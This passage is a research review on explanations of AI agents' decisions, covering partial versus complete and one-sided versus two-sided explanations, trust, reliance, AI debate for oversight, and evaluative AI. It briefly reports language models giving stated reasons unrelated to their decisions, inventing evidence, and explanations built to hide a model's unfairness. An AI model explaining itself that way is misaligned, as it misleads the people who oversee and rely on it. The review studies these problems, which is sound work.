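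In the experiments by Septon and colleagues, people who saw reward bars gave better answers than people who watched video summaries, but were no more confident or satisfied. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of three ways to highlight the important parts of an image. Which one was best depended on whether they were judged by users' ratings, tests of users' understanding or automatic measures.

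The same paper points out a gap in the evidence on soundness. Earlier experiments showed that clearly wrong explanations make people and AI perform worse together, but this could be because people trust the AI too much or too little, not because they misunderstand it. Those experiments also compared correct explanations only with deliberately misleading ones, although most real explanations fall in between.

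Such differences in method may explain why the findings conflict. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that an earlier survey found inconsistent effects on understanding, trust and performance, which it attributed mainly to the different ways researchers had measured them. Even *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff's recent comparison of full and contrastive explanations, recorded whether people believed they understood the system.

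### Noticing what is missing

A partial explanation would do less harm if users could tell that it was partial, but the music study suggests that they judge this poorly. Although all participants had received a full list of the features the recommender could use, every one of them assumed at some point that it used information it did not have, such as the tone of the singer's voice. One person read the list several times and still asked whether the program considered the lyrics. When asked whether the explanations included every important detail, participants gave an average of 13 out of 21, though those with the soundest and most complete explanations gave 18.

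Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, similarly found that users read information into explanations that did not contain it, and were overconfident in these misreadings. Users were also more likely to misinterpret explanations that were easy to understand. This is a particular risk for partial explanations, which are usually easier to follow.

People judge how complete an explanation is partly by its structure. In *How people detect incomplete explanations*, Korman and Khemlani asked 51 people to act as teachers and grade explanations of invented things from 1 (definitely incomplete) to 5 (definitely complete). In one explanation, releasing a valve caused a factory machine called a Zindo to engage a pump, and engaging the pump caused it to narrow an aperture. Causal chains like this scored 3.56 on average, while explanations with two separate causes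 of the same event scored 3.02 and those with one cause and two separate effects scored 2.84. A second experiment with 50 people produced the same order, with averages of 3.26, 2.83 and 2.64.

Korman and Khemlani propose that people judge an explanation complete if they can picture everything in it as a single sequence of events. In their theory, separate causes make an explanation feel unfinished because people have to imagine more than one possibility. In the first experiment, an explanation with a single cause scored only 2.71, so adding an intermediate step made an explanation seem more complete even though the step ruled out no other causes.

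This could favour partial explanations of an agent's decisions. The rescue robot's reasons form a chain: the fracture was open, so the injury was severe, so the man needed a hospital. Adding that a broken arm is normally a minor injury interrupts the chain. If the theory extends to such cases, users might judge the complete explanation less complete than the partial one. Korman and Khemlani used only causes that helped bring about an event, so their experiments do not show whether the theory extends this far.

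Researchers' questionnaires can also fail to detect what an explanation leaves out. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) measures "explanation completeness" by asking whether the explanations gave enough reasons to support the AI's advice and whether they expressed its uncertainty. An explanation with no opposing reasons could get full marks on the first question, and a confidence percentage might be enough for the second.

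### When people want more detail

People sometimes prefer simple explanations and sometimes complex ones, according to psychological studies reviewed in *Explainable agency* (Blom, Singh and colleagues, 2024). In studies by Tania Lombrozo, people generally favoured simpler explanations of alien diseases, but chose the more probable explanation when they knew the probabilities, even if it was more complex. Zemla and colleagues collected explanations from websites such as Reddit and Wikipedia, and found that people rated those with more causal mechanisms more highly. Johnson and colleagues found that people preferred simplicity more strongly in physical matters than in social ones. Lim and Oppenheimer found that people generally liked detail, especially when the event was complex.

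Blom and colleagues ran a study with a program that uses a chain of logical steps to infer events such as fog or illegal fishing. The program can shorten its explanations by leaving out repetition, the rules that connect facts to conclusions, or background knowledge. The researchers analysed ratings from 111 people who compared longer and shorter versions. In 10 of the 18 comparisons, people rated the longer version significantly higher on all five questions, including one about whether it was complete.

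More detail did not always help. When the longer version only repeated facts, 65% of participants said it added nothing. People also did not want an explanation of a predicted heatwave to tell them that 35 degrees is more than 24 or 25. They most valued the rules that connected the facts. One participant called an explanation of fog "disjointed" because it listed weather conditions without explaining what they led to. One of five defence experts in a smaller study pointed out that, by the program's definition, "illegal fishing activities" need not involve any fish, so nobody could follow the conclusion without the rule. The rescue robot's partial answer about the shelter also left out the rule connecting the facts.

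Blom and colleagues caution that they measured which explanations people preferred, not whether the explanations helped anyone make a decision. Their program explains a conclusion by presenting its proof, which contains only the steps that lead to the conclusion, so even the longest version included no evidence against it. Participants who asked for more detail were asking for a better connected argument for the conclusion, and the study does not show whether they would have welcomed evidence against it.

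## Effects on trust and acceptance

An explanation can change how much users trust an agent, whether they accept a particular decision, and whether they keep using the agent. Trust is a feeling about the agent in general, and researchers usually measure it by asking people. Acceptance and continued use can vary independently of trust. A hospital coordinator might distrust the rescue robot but agree that it was right to bring in the man with the open fracture, or might trust the robot but stop using it because it is slow.

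### Full, contrastive and no explanations

After measuring the length of contrastive answers, Winikoff tested them on people in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*. Participants recruited online read three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone. One group received a full explanation of each action, another a contrastive explanation, and the third no explanation. After excluding people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust, Winikoff analysed responses from 104 of the 161 people who responded, about 35 per group.

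In one scenario, the robot mixes the batter by hand. The full explanation is that it wants to make pancake mix, wants to make pancakes and has no mixer. The contrastive explanation is only that it has no mixer.

Participants rated their trust in each system from 1 to 5 after three scenarios about it. Those who received contrastive explanations trusted both the robot (p = 0.009) and the drone (p = 0.042) more than those who received full explanations.

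| Median trust | Contrastive | None | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake robot | 3.5 | 3.33 | 3.0 or 3.17 |
| Rescue drone | 3.67 | 3.5 | 3.17 or 3.0 |

The paper lists the two medians for full explanations in opposite orders in two passages, so it is unclear which belongs to which system. Either way, they are the lowest in the table. But neither kind of explanation differed significantly from no explanation, so the experiment doesn't show that explaining an action makes people trust a system more.

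After each scenario, participants also said whether the system had done what it should. In two of the pancake scenarios, people given contrastive explanations were more confident that it had than people given full ones. In two other scenarios, where the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula and where the drone flew towards a charging station, people given full explanations were less confident than people given none. These were also the only two scenarios in which participants significantly preferred the full explanation when they later compared both versions, so people can prefer an explanation that makes others less confident in the decision. The groups did not differ significantly in how they rated the quality of their explanations or in whether they found the level of detail about right.

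Winikoff suggests that explanations that are too long or complex may reduce trust. But in both scenarios about a drone delivering supplies, the full explanation mentions a task of guiding the first responder, although the drone had agreed to make a delivery. The contrastive explanations leave this out, so some participants may have lost trust because of this apparent mistake rather than the length.

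The contrastive answers kept the reasons that ruled out the alternative, so they were not partial explanations. For example, the missing mixer explains why the robot did not use one, but it would be an odd reason for making pancakes. The full answers were not complete explanations either, because none mentioned anything in favour of the alternative, such as the fresher ingredients a shop would have provided. They mainly added goals that participants could have guessed, such as making pancakes. The experiment is evidence that giving obvious reasons can reduce trust, but it doesn't show what happens when an agent admits a reason against its decision.

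Additional detail can also increase trust, as it did in Anik and Bunt's study, which gave participants details about training data that they could not have guessed. Contrastive explanations may have benefits besides trust. Winikoff cites a 2021 study of autonomous vehicles by Daniel Omeiza and colleagues, in which contrastive explanations made people better at deciding who was accountable for a collision or near miss than ordinary "why" explanations did, but did not improve their understanding.

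### Reasons that deal with the alternatives

An earlier survey suggests that people prefer explanations that deal with the options they had in mind. Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, asked people to imagine a phone assistant called SAM. Its user normally walks or cycles home, but one day SAM buys a bus ticket without being asked. Participants ranked five explanations built from four kinds of information:

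- Facts: no bicycle was available, but the user had money for the bus.
- Preference: the bus was quicker than walking, and SAM believed that speed mattered most to the user.
- Goal: SAM wanted to let the user catch the bus.
- Link: the user needed a ticket to take the bus.

| Explanation | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Facts and preference | First |
| All four kinds | Joint second |
| Preference only | Joint second |
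| Facts and goal | Joint last |
| Facts only | Joint last |

Including the preference multiplied the odds that people would favour an explanation by about 11. Including the facts multiplied them by 2.3, and including the goal by 1.7. Including the link reduced the odds by 69%, but it appeared only in the longest explanation, so people may have disliked the length rather than the link.

Winikoff and Sidorenko conclude that explanations with a single belief or desire, which earlier researchers had used, are too short. The ranking only partly supports this, since the preference alone did as well as all four kinds together. The results also fit a different account, in which the user wants to know why SAM chose the bus over both walking and cycling. The facts rule out cycling, and the preference explains why SAM chose the bus over walking. The top-ranked explanation covers both alternatives, while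 the two ranked last don't explain why the user could not simply walk.

Even the winning explanation omits walking's advantages, such as being free. The survey asked about trust in SAM only after participants had seen all five explanations, so it can't show which explanation produced the most trust. It found a moderate correlation of 0.46 between trust in SAM and trust in technology generally. In the later experiment, Winikoff found correlations of 0.52 for the pancake robot and 0.38 for the drone. Measured trust in an agent therefore partly reflects an attitude people had before they encountered it.

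### Accuracy and disappointment

An agent's accuracy can matter more than its explanations. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, asked people to decide whether tweets were offensive. Participants judged 15 tweets on their own, then again with a program's answers beside them. The program was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. Some participants saw no explanation, some saw the four words that had most influenced each answer, and some saw four random words, which looked like an explanation but were unsound. The researchers analysed answers from 286 people in nine groups.

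| Accuracy of the program | Trust with no explanation | Trust with influential words | Trust with random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Trust rose with the programs' accuracy, and neither kind of explanation increased it. Explanations reduced trust in the best program, perhaps because people expected it to reason as they did and the highlighted words showed that it did not. With the middling program, only the unsound explanations reduced trust. People also rated the worst program as much less predictable than the best, although it was equally predictable because it always gave the opposite answer to the best program's.

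People's behaviour didn't match the trust they reported. When the best program made a mistake, people who saw the influential words highlighted abandoned their own correct answer in 36% of cases, compared with 6% for people who saw no explanation, even though the group without explanations reported more trust. These percentages are uncertain because each participant had only about one chance to make this error with the best program, and Papenmeier and colleagues call the behavioural results ambiguous. The highlights didn't distinguish words that supported the program's answer from words that counted against it, so the experiment tested soundness but not the effect of opposing reasons.

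Users' reactions also depend on whether they expected the decision. Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, studied 103 students on an online course who graded their own essays and one another's. An algorithm adjusted the peer grades to allow for harsh, generous or unreliable graders. Each student received one of three levels of information. The lowest level gave only the final grade. The middle level added a description of the adjustment and why it was needed. The highest level also showed the individual peer grades and how the algorithm had changed them.

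Students then rated how well they understood the process, how fair and accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade them fairly. Kizilcec averaged these ratings into a trust score from 0 to 6.

| Information | Trust when the grade was lower than expected | Trust when it was not |
|---|---|---|
| Final grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Plus description of the adjustment | 3.72 | 3.70 |
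| Plus individual grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

The level of information had no significant effect on trust overall, but it mattered for students whose grade was more than two points below the one they had given themselves. When shown only the final grade, these students trusted the process much less than other students did. Adding a description of the adjustment removed this gap, and adding the individual grades brought it back.

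In this study, the individual grades come closest to opposing reasons. A disappointed student might have seen that one peer had given a higher grade and that the algorithm had lowered that grade. Kizilcec suggests that the extra information either confused students or turned their attention from the fairness of the procedure back to the disappointing result. Students did report understanding the process less well when given the individual grades than when given the description alone.

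The study is often relevant to designers because it suggests that trust peaks at a middle level of transparency, but the evidence for a peak is limited. The published tests compare disappointed students with other students at each level, but don't compare disappointed students at the middle and highest levels. The study also combines understanding, fairness and trust in other people into one score, so readers can't tell which of these the individual grades damaged.

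### Admitting an objection and answering it

Psychologists have long studied whether speakers are more convincing when they mention the case against their own conclusion. A one-sided message gives only supporting reasons. A two-sided message also mentions objections, and it either refutes them or leaves them standing. The robot that brought in the washing could give its owner any of these messages:

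- One-sided: the forecast gave rain for four o'clock.
- Two-sided, with the objection left standing: the forecast gave rain for four o'clock, although the weather station reported dry air.
- Two-sided, with the objection refuted: the forecast gave rain for four o'clock. The weather station reported dry air, but its last reading was from the previous evening.

A partial explanation resembles a one-sided message, and a complete explanation resembles one that refutes the objection, because it includes the defeater.

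*Balanced Arguments Are More Persuasive* describes Daniel O'Keefe's 1999 review of this research, which combined 107 studies with a total of 20,111 participants. Outside advertising, O'Keefe found that messages that refuted objections were more credible and more persuasive than one-sided messages. Messages that raised objections without refuting them were less persuasive than one-sided messages and no more credible. In advertising, refuting objections made no significant difference, though few studies had tested it.

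Allen (1991), in *Meta-analysis comparing the persuasiveness of one-sided and two-sided messages*, had already found the same order, with refuting objections working best, ignoring them second, and mentioning them without an answer last. The results did not fit the theory that the best kind of message depends on whether the audience already agrees with the speaker. They were a better fit for the discounting hypothesis, which holds that audiences give less weight to speakers who seem to be hiding the other side.

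If these findings apply to agents, a designer who adds opposing reasons to an explanation should also include what defeated them. Some complete explanations from agents leave this out. In the tie over the hospital bed, the rescue robot's complete explanation would mention the report that no bed was available but not the rule that broke the tie, so the objection would go unanswered. By O'Keefe's results, this explanation would be less persuasive than the partial one, which mentions only the new beds.

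Agents that add up numerical values raise a similar difficulty, because advantages can outweigh an objection without refuting it. The rescue robot can show the hospital coordinator that the main road is better overall, but the coordinator may still feel that the objection about energy is unanswered.

The effect of refuting an objection may also be too small or variable for designers to rely on. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices people face when writing a message. The average effect of a choice, measured as a correlation, was typically about 0.10. If half of an audience accepts a message overall, a correlation of 0.10 means about 55% accept the better version and 45% the worse one.

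The researchers also calculated prediction intervals, which estimate where the result of the next similar study is likely to fall. These intervals generally included both positive and negative values, even when the researchers took several conditions into account, so the version that is better on average could do worse in a particular case. The designer of an agent would therefore have to test a complete explanation on the agent's own users before expecting it to be more persuasive.

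Being persuasive is also different from being informative. An owner who hears about the weather station may decide that the robot should have believed it. The explanation has then helped the owner judge the decision without persuading them that it was right. Conversely, a refutation can persuade people even if the speaker thought of it only after the decision. This is a particular concern with language-model agents, whose stated reasons may have played no part in the decision.

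### Recommendations with pros and cons

Recommender systems offer a more direct test, since they can list the drawbacks of whatever they recommend. Naveed, Donkers and Ziegler (2018), in *Argumentation-Based Explanations in Recommender Systems*, asked 60 university students to choose digital cameras using a mock-up of a recommender. All participants saw the same five cameras, but each group of 20 received a different kind of explanation:

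- Basic: these were the cameras that web users rated most highly.
- Positive only: the cameras had features that the participant liked, and people with similar tastes had rated them well.
- Pros and cons: the explanation gave positive and negative points about each camera, along with information about styles of photography and reviews by professional and amateur photographers.

Participants rated the system from 1 to 5 on 12 measures. The table gives the averages for the measures closest to trust and acceptance.

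| Measure | Basic | Positive only | Pros and cons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the explanation | 2.87 | 3.75 | 4.35 |
| Enough information | 3.50 | 3.85 | 4.20 |
| Confidence and trust | 3.48 | 3.50 | 3.80 |
| Overall satisfaction | 3.30 | 3.60 | 4.15 |
| Intention to use the system | 2.55 | 3.13 | 3.56 |
| Intention to buy | 3.25 | 3.35 | 3.75 |

The version with pros and cons had the highest average on every measure in the table. It scored significantly higher than the basic version on explanation quality, information, satisfaction and intention to use the system, but not on trust or intention to buy. The main analysis found no significant advantage over the positive-only version, which is the relevant comparison for partial and complete explanations.

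Naveed and colleagues did find such an advantage, only for explanation quality and only when they accounted for how much participants relied on intuition. They conclude that intuitive thinkers benefit more from explanations than rational thinkers do. But the analysis split 60 people across many intuition scores, leaving very few to compare at each score, so it's weak evidence that the benefit depends on how people think.

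Even a clear advantage would not have shown that the drawbacks were responsible, because the version with pros and cons also added reviews, ratings and advice about photography. Naveed and colleagues suggest that its wording may have raised people's intention to use the system by assuring them that a camera was perfect for their needs. The explanations followed the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, moving from a fact about the user's preferences to evidence from similar users and then to further backing. None of these steps required the system to answer the drawbacks it mentioned, so the study can't separate the effect of refuting objections from that of merely listing them.

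Telling users what they would have to give up may increase one part of trust, their belief in the system's integrity. In a review of earlier work, Kizilcec describes an online shopping experiment that added several kinds of explanation to product recommendations and found this effect for explanations of trade-offs. This is roughly what the discounting hypothesis would predict, since a seller who mentions a drawback seems to be hiding less.

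### Following advice and continuing to use an agent

People may accept a decision because they were given a reason, almost regardless of what the reason is. Papenmeier and colleagues describe a 1978 study by Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which people complied with a request more often when it came with a reason. A nonsensical reason worked almost as well as a meaningful one. When complying had more serious consequences, people paid attention and a meaningful reason worked better. A partial explanation of a low-stakes decision might therefore win about as much acceptance as a complete one.

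Explanations can also increase acceptance without increasing trust. In 2008, Henriette Cramer and colleagues studied a system that recommended works of art. Kizilcec reports that explaining its recommendations led people to accept more of them but not to trust the system more. According to Papenmeier and colleagues, Cramer's team suggested that explanations reveal a system's limits and the preferences it has failed to meet, which could cancel out any gain in trust.

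The strongest evidence about use over time suggests the opposite. *Evaluating Cognitive and Affective Intelligent Agent Explanations in a Long-Term Health-Support Application* (Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues, 2019) studied children aged 6 to 14 with type 1 diabetes, who used a health-support system with a virtual robot for two and a half to three months. The robot asked quiz questions, gave tips about diabetes and suggested tasks, such as watching a video. Each child alternated between periods in which the robot gave explanations based on its beliefs and goals, explanations that used emotions, or no explanations.

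The researchers measured the children's behavior instead of asking how they felt. Children followed the robot's task suggestions more often when it gave no explanation. The explanations had no detectable effect on how often children continued a quiz or asked for another tip, the measures closest to continued use. In the camera study, by contrast, participants reported a stronger intention to use a system that gave pros and cons, but they had seen only a mock-up.

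The result surprised the researchers. *Explaining Robot Behaviour* (Kaptein, 2020), the thesis that includes this experiment, notes that it conflicts with earlier work on explanations and on teaching. The result may not apply to adults, since another experiment in the thesis found that adults were more likely than children to prefer explanations based on a robot's goals over those based on its beliefs. The published summaries don't mention any explanations that gave reasons against a suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show whether children would have reacted differently to those.

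According to Winikoff, Kaptein's team suggested one possible cause, that the robot told children things they already knew. A child who has used the system for two months may not need to hear again why it's useful to learn about diabetes. This fits both the lower trust in the robot that explained it wanted to make pancakes and Kizilcec's advice to adapt explanations to what users expect. An interface could explain its procedure when a result is likely to disappoint someone, and let other users ask for more information.

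## Effects on relying on an agent that may be wrong

If an explanation makes a hospital coordinator trust the rescue robot more, the coordinator will accept more of its decisions, including the wrong ones. Researchers therefore look for appropriate reliance, which means following an agent when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. They call following wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance.

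### Measuring appropriate reliance

Two rates describe how well someone relies on an agent: the share of correct advice they follow, F, and the share of wrong advice they overrule, O. If the agent is right with probability p, then

user's accuracy = pF + (1 − p)O

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) measured both rates in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave high-school graduates hard problems from an engineering entrance exam, with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Each person judged whether each of eight answers was correct, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. Each group had 25 people. One group saw only the answers, another also saw an argument that each answer was correct, and a third saw arguments for and against each answer. The last two columns of the table apply the formula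 to an AI that is right 50% or 90% of the time.

| What people saw | Followed correct answers | Overruled wrong answers | Accuracy if the AI is 50% right | Accuracy if the AI is 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 46% | 53% | 59% |
| Argument for | 74% | 42% | 58% | 71% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 53% | 60% | 66% |
| (Someone who always follows) | 100% | 0% | 50% | 90% |

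The one-sided argument made people accept more answers, both correct and wrong. Compared with the answer alone, the two-sided version made people accept more correct answers and fewer wrong ones. Compared with the one-sided argument, it made people 6.3 percentage points less likely to accept a correct answer and 11.1 points more likely to reject a wrong one, so it gives better accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 64% of the time. But if accepting a wrong answer does five times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the two-sided version is better until the AI is right about 90% of the time.

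These rates are uncertain because each group judged only about 100 wrong answers. The 11-point difference could be due to chance, and Palod and colleagues report no significance tests for it. False trust, which they measure as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest (47%) among people who saw no explanation, even though they conclude that explanations increased it. When people said they already knew the answer to a problem, they judged the AI correctly less often with arguments on both sides (62%) than with no explanation (80%).

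People rated 83% of the one-sided arguments helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written those arguments afterwards. They rated 72% of the two-sided arguments and 57% of DeepSeek R1's actual reasoning helpful.

### Reasons for one answer or for two

Earlier experiments found a similar trade-off. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge whether reviews of beers and books were positive and to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Each condition of each task had about 100 participants. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions, roughly as often as people working alone, so always following it was not the best strategy.

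The AI always showed its answer and its confidence. In some conditions it also explained its top answer, by highlighting words in a review or giving a short argument for a logic question. In others it explained its top two answers. One book review opened with praise and ended with criticism, and the AI wrongly classified it as positive with 63% confidence. A reader who saw only the praise highlighted might read no further, but highlighting the ending too would give them a reason to doubt the AI.

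People who saw the AI's answer and confidence classified 89% of the beer reviews correctly, more than the AI or people did alone. When the AI also explained its top answer, accuracy was 88%. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks, and accuracy did not differ significantly between explaining one answer and explaining two. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining only the top answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. For book reviews, it helped people catch the AI's mistakes, perhaps because most of those mistakes were easy to see.

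Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining the second answer only when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their accuracy did not rise significantly. They may have become more suspicious without getting better at telling which of the uncertain answers were wrong.

The difference between showing one side and showing both was larger in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023). Each participant judged 20 claims, half of them true, and each group had 16 people. One group read an explanation by ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) that included its verdict, which was right for 78% of claims. Another read ChatGPT's arguments for and against the claim, side by side, with no verdict. A third read passages from Wikipedia.

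| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 56% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |

With the two-sided explanation, accuracy was 21 points higher when ChatGPT was wrong and 14 points lower when it was right, so the explanation would improve overall accuracy only if ChatGPT were right less than 60% of the time. Wikipedia passages did about as well as the two-sided explanation but took two and a half minutes per claim to read, compared with one minute for the one-sided explanation.

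Si and colleagues gave the two-sided group a counter-argument but also removed the AI's verdict, so either change could have reduced over-reliance. Palod and colleagues showed the AI's answer to every group, which makes their comparison cleaner, though their results are less certain.

The two-sided explanations sometimes misled people because ChatGPT invented evidence for the wrong side. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in career wins. ChatGPT repeated this in the supporting argument but correctly ranked him fifth in the opposing one, and readers had no way to tell which was right. In other cases both arguments pointed to the same answer, and people took this as a clue that the answer was right. A more capable model might argue the wrong side well enough to remove that clue.

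### One advocate or two

Researchers studying how people could supervise AI systems more capable than they are have run similar experiments with live arguments. In a debate, two AI advocates defend opposite answers and a judge chooses between them. For comparison, other judges hear a single advocate, which the researchers assign to the wrong answer half the time.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged factual claims about the disease before and after questioning either one GPT-4o advocate or two in a debate, with 448 sessions of each type. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with two advocates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with one. The advantage of debate over a single advocate was 15 points for people with mainstream views.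 For sceptics it was 5 points, which was not statistically significant.

A single advocate did little good because judges often sided with it when it was wrong. In the published breakdown, judges ended up agreeing with a correct advocate in 84% of sessions but overruled a wrong one in only 37%. When judges who started with the right answer heard an advocate for the wrong one, about half changed their minds. If judges kept to these rates, a single advocate would need to be right about 70% of the time to do as well as a debate.

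The three experiments put the break-even accuracy between 60% and 70%. These figures are rough, and people would probably follow an adviser more readily if they knew it was reliable. Still, the figures suggest that testing with an AI that is right half the time, as Rahman and Palod both did, favours two-sided arguments.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and ten scientific and technological topics unfamiliar to most people, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Judges chose between two statements, read the arguments and chose again. Their accuracy rose significantly after a debate, from 41.3% to 57.6%, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after they read one advocate's arguments. The debate group started ten points lower, so comparing the gains probably overstates the benefit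 of a second advocate. Its final accuracy was nine points higher than the other group's.

Judges were correct more often when they were confident after a debate. Across the debate and deliberation groups, 61% of all judgments were correct, compared with 74% of those made with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. A designer could therefore send low-confidence cases to someone else. Weighting several judges' votes by confidence gave 65% accuracy, while letting judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy.

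When other AI models acted as judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, but that drop was not significant. In earlier work described by Carro and colleagues, debate beat a single advocate when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. Without such a text, it did not consistently beat letting judges answer directly.

### Evidence in place of a recommendation

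Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes that decision aids stop recommending an answer by default. He compares two imaginary friends. Bluster always says what you should do and why. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which they would prefer, only three chose Bluster.

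Miller calls the alternative "evaluative AI". In his example, a program helps a doctor diagnose a mark on a patient's skin. It highlights the three most likely of seven possible diagnoses, without ranking them. The doctor picks one to examine, such as basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer. The program lists evidence for it (the mark is on the back, has scarring and sometimes bleeds) and against it (the mark is asymmetrical, itchy and has recently changed colour). The doctor can then examine the other diagnoses in the same way before deciding.

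The argument for this design is that a recommendation makes people fixate on one option. Miller thinks contrastive explanations don't solve this, because they give only the reasons for the recommended option and against the others. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who formed an early hypothesis and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions. Those who kept an open mind about every option did little better than those who fixated on one.

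Tests of the proposal have given conflicting results. In *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024), people classified house prices as low, medium or high from six facts about each house. Those who received evidence for and against each option made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than those who received recommendations, though under-reliance increased slightly.

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no such benefit. 375 people in Germany each estimated, for four individuals, the probability that the individual earned more than the median income, based on 20 facts such as age and education. Kornowicz scored the estimates with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

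| Help from the AI | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request, as Miller proposes | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, but the groups that saw evidence were significantly slower than the two that did not. The evidence came from the AI's calculation, split into facts that raised its estimate and facts that lowered it. The group that saw this evidence with the recommendation therefore received something close to a complete explanation, but was not significantly more accurate than people with no help. Kornowicz's experiment had no group that saw the recommendation with only the supporting evidence, so it cannot show whether the opposing evidence helped or hurt.

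The two experiments differed in several ways that could explain the conflict. Le and colleagues showed some evidence by default, whereas Kornowicz's participants had to press a button to see any. Kornowicz's AI was also not much better at the task than the participants, so they had little to gain from using it well.

### When the system knows more than the user

One objection to Miller's proposal is that when an agent is right far more often than its user, weighing the evidence can lead the user to overrule good advice. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested two-sided arguments under conditions closer to ordinary use. They told 192 people that a language model was right most of the time but not always, then gave each person four hard questions about law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. The model's initial answer was right for exactly three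 of the four. All participants could question the model, but half first read its arguments for both possible answers.

People who read both arguments moved less towards the model's answer. They were more accurate on questions the model got wrong, although the researchers had not planned that analysis. Over all questions, their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the planned test showed no significant benefit. The model alone scored 75%. Reading both arguments made people's probability estimates worse, with a Brier score of 0.376 compared with 0.329.

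Recchia and colleagues describe a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, in which people working with an AI usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than people alone. When people were better, the combination usually did better than either alone.

Miller accepts part of the objection. He recommends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, and says that recommendations may be best for decisions made in large numbers. Evaluative AI is also sometimes impractical for autonomous agents. The garden robot cannot give its owner the evidence and wait if rain is an hour away and the owner is at work. It could do so when the decision can wait, or when its sources disagree and a mistake would be serious.

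### True explanations that mislead

Users can also rely too much on an agent when its explanation omits a reason they would have objected to. In 2020, Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani tested explanations that hid a model's unfairness by leaving out the features users would find unacceptable. According to Xuan and colleagues, these explanations came from a simpler model that approximated the unfair one but looked fair. A user could fully understand such an explanation and still not discover the unfairness. Xuan and colleagues note that people can place high trust in unfaithful explanations however well they understand them.

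An explanation can mislead people even if nobody intends it to. The explanations that people misread in Xuan and colleagues' study were all true. Depending on the type of explanation, between 50% and 85% of people correctly understood what it stated, but far fewer recognised what it left open. Even for counterfactual explanations, which had the best result, only 39% realised that the list of changes did not also show how important each factor was.

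*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a second explanation that corrects the most likely misunderstanding of the first. A warning that listed everything the first explanation doesn't cover would be too long to be useful. Suppose a program predicts a high risk of heart attack and shows that cholesterol contributed most. The patient may conclude that lowering cholesterol alone would be enough. A counterfactual explanation could add that slightly lower blood pressure and more exercise would change the prediction. The first explanation also corrects a misunderstanding of the counterfactual, which by itself might have suggested that blood pressure and exercise mattered most.

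To choose a pair, the designer estimates how much understandable information each explanation contains, H, and how much the two share, I. The gain from adding explanation Y to explanation X is

IG(Y, X) = H(Y) − I(X; Y)

A second explanation should add a lot to the first, but the two need some overlap, or users will struggle to connect them. Decision rules and counterfactuals make a poor pair because both describe which values lead to which outcome. A counterfactual for one patient and a ranking of factors across all patients also pair poorly, because they have too little in common. The researchers have not yet tested the framework with users, and they acknowledge that a pair of explanations could overload people or reduce their trust.

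The same approach could help a designer decide which opposing reasons to include. Someone who hears only about the forecast is likely to infer that all the robot's information pointed to rain. Mentioning the weather station would correct this false impression, whereas giving more evidence for rain, though accurate, would strengthen it.

### Complete explanations of wrong decisions

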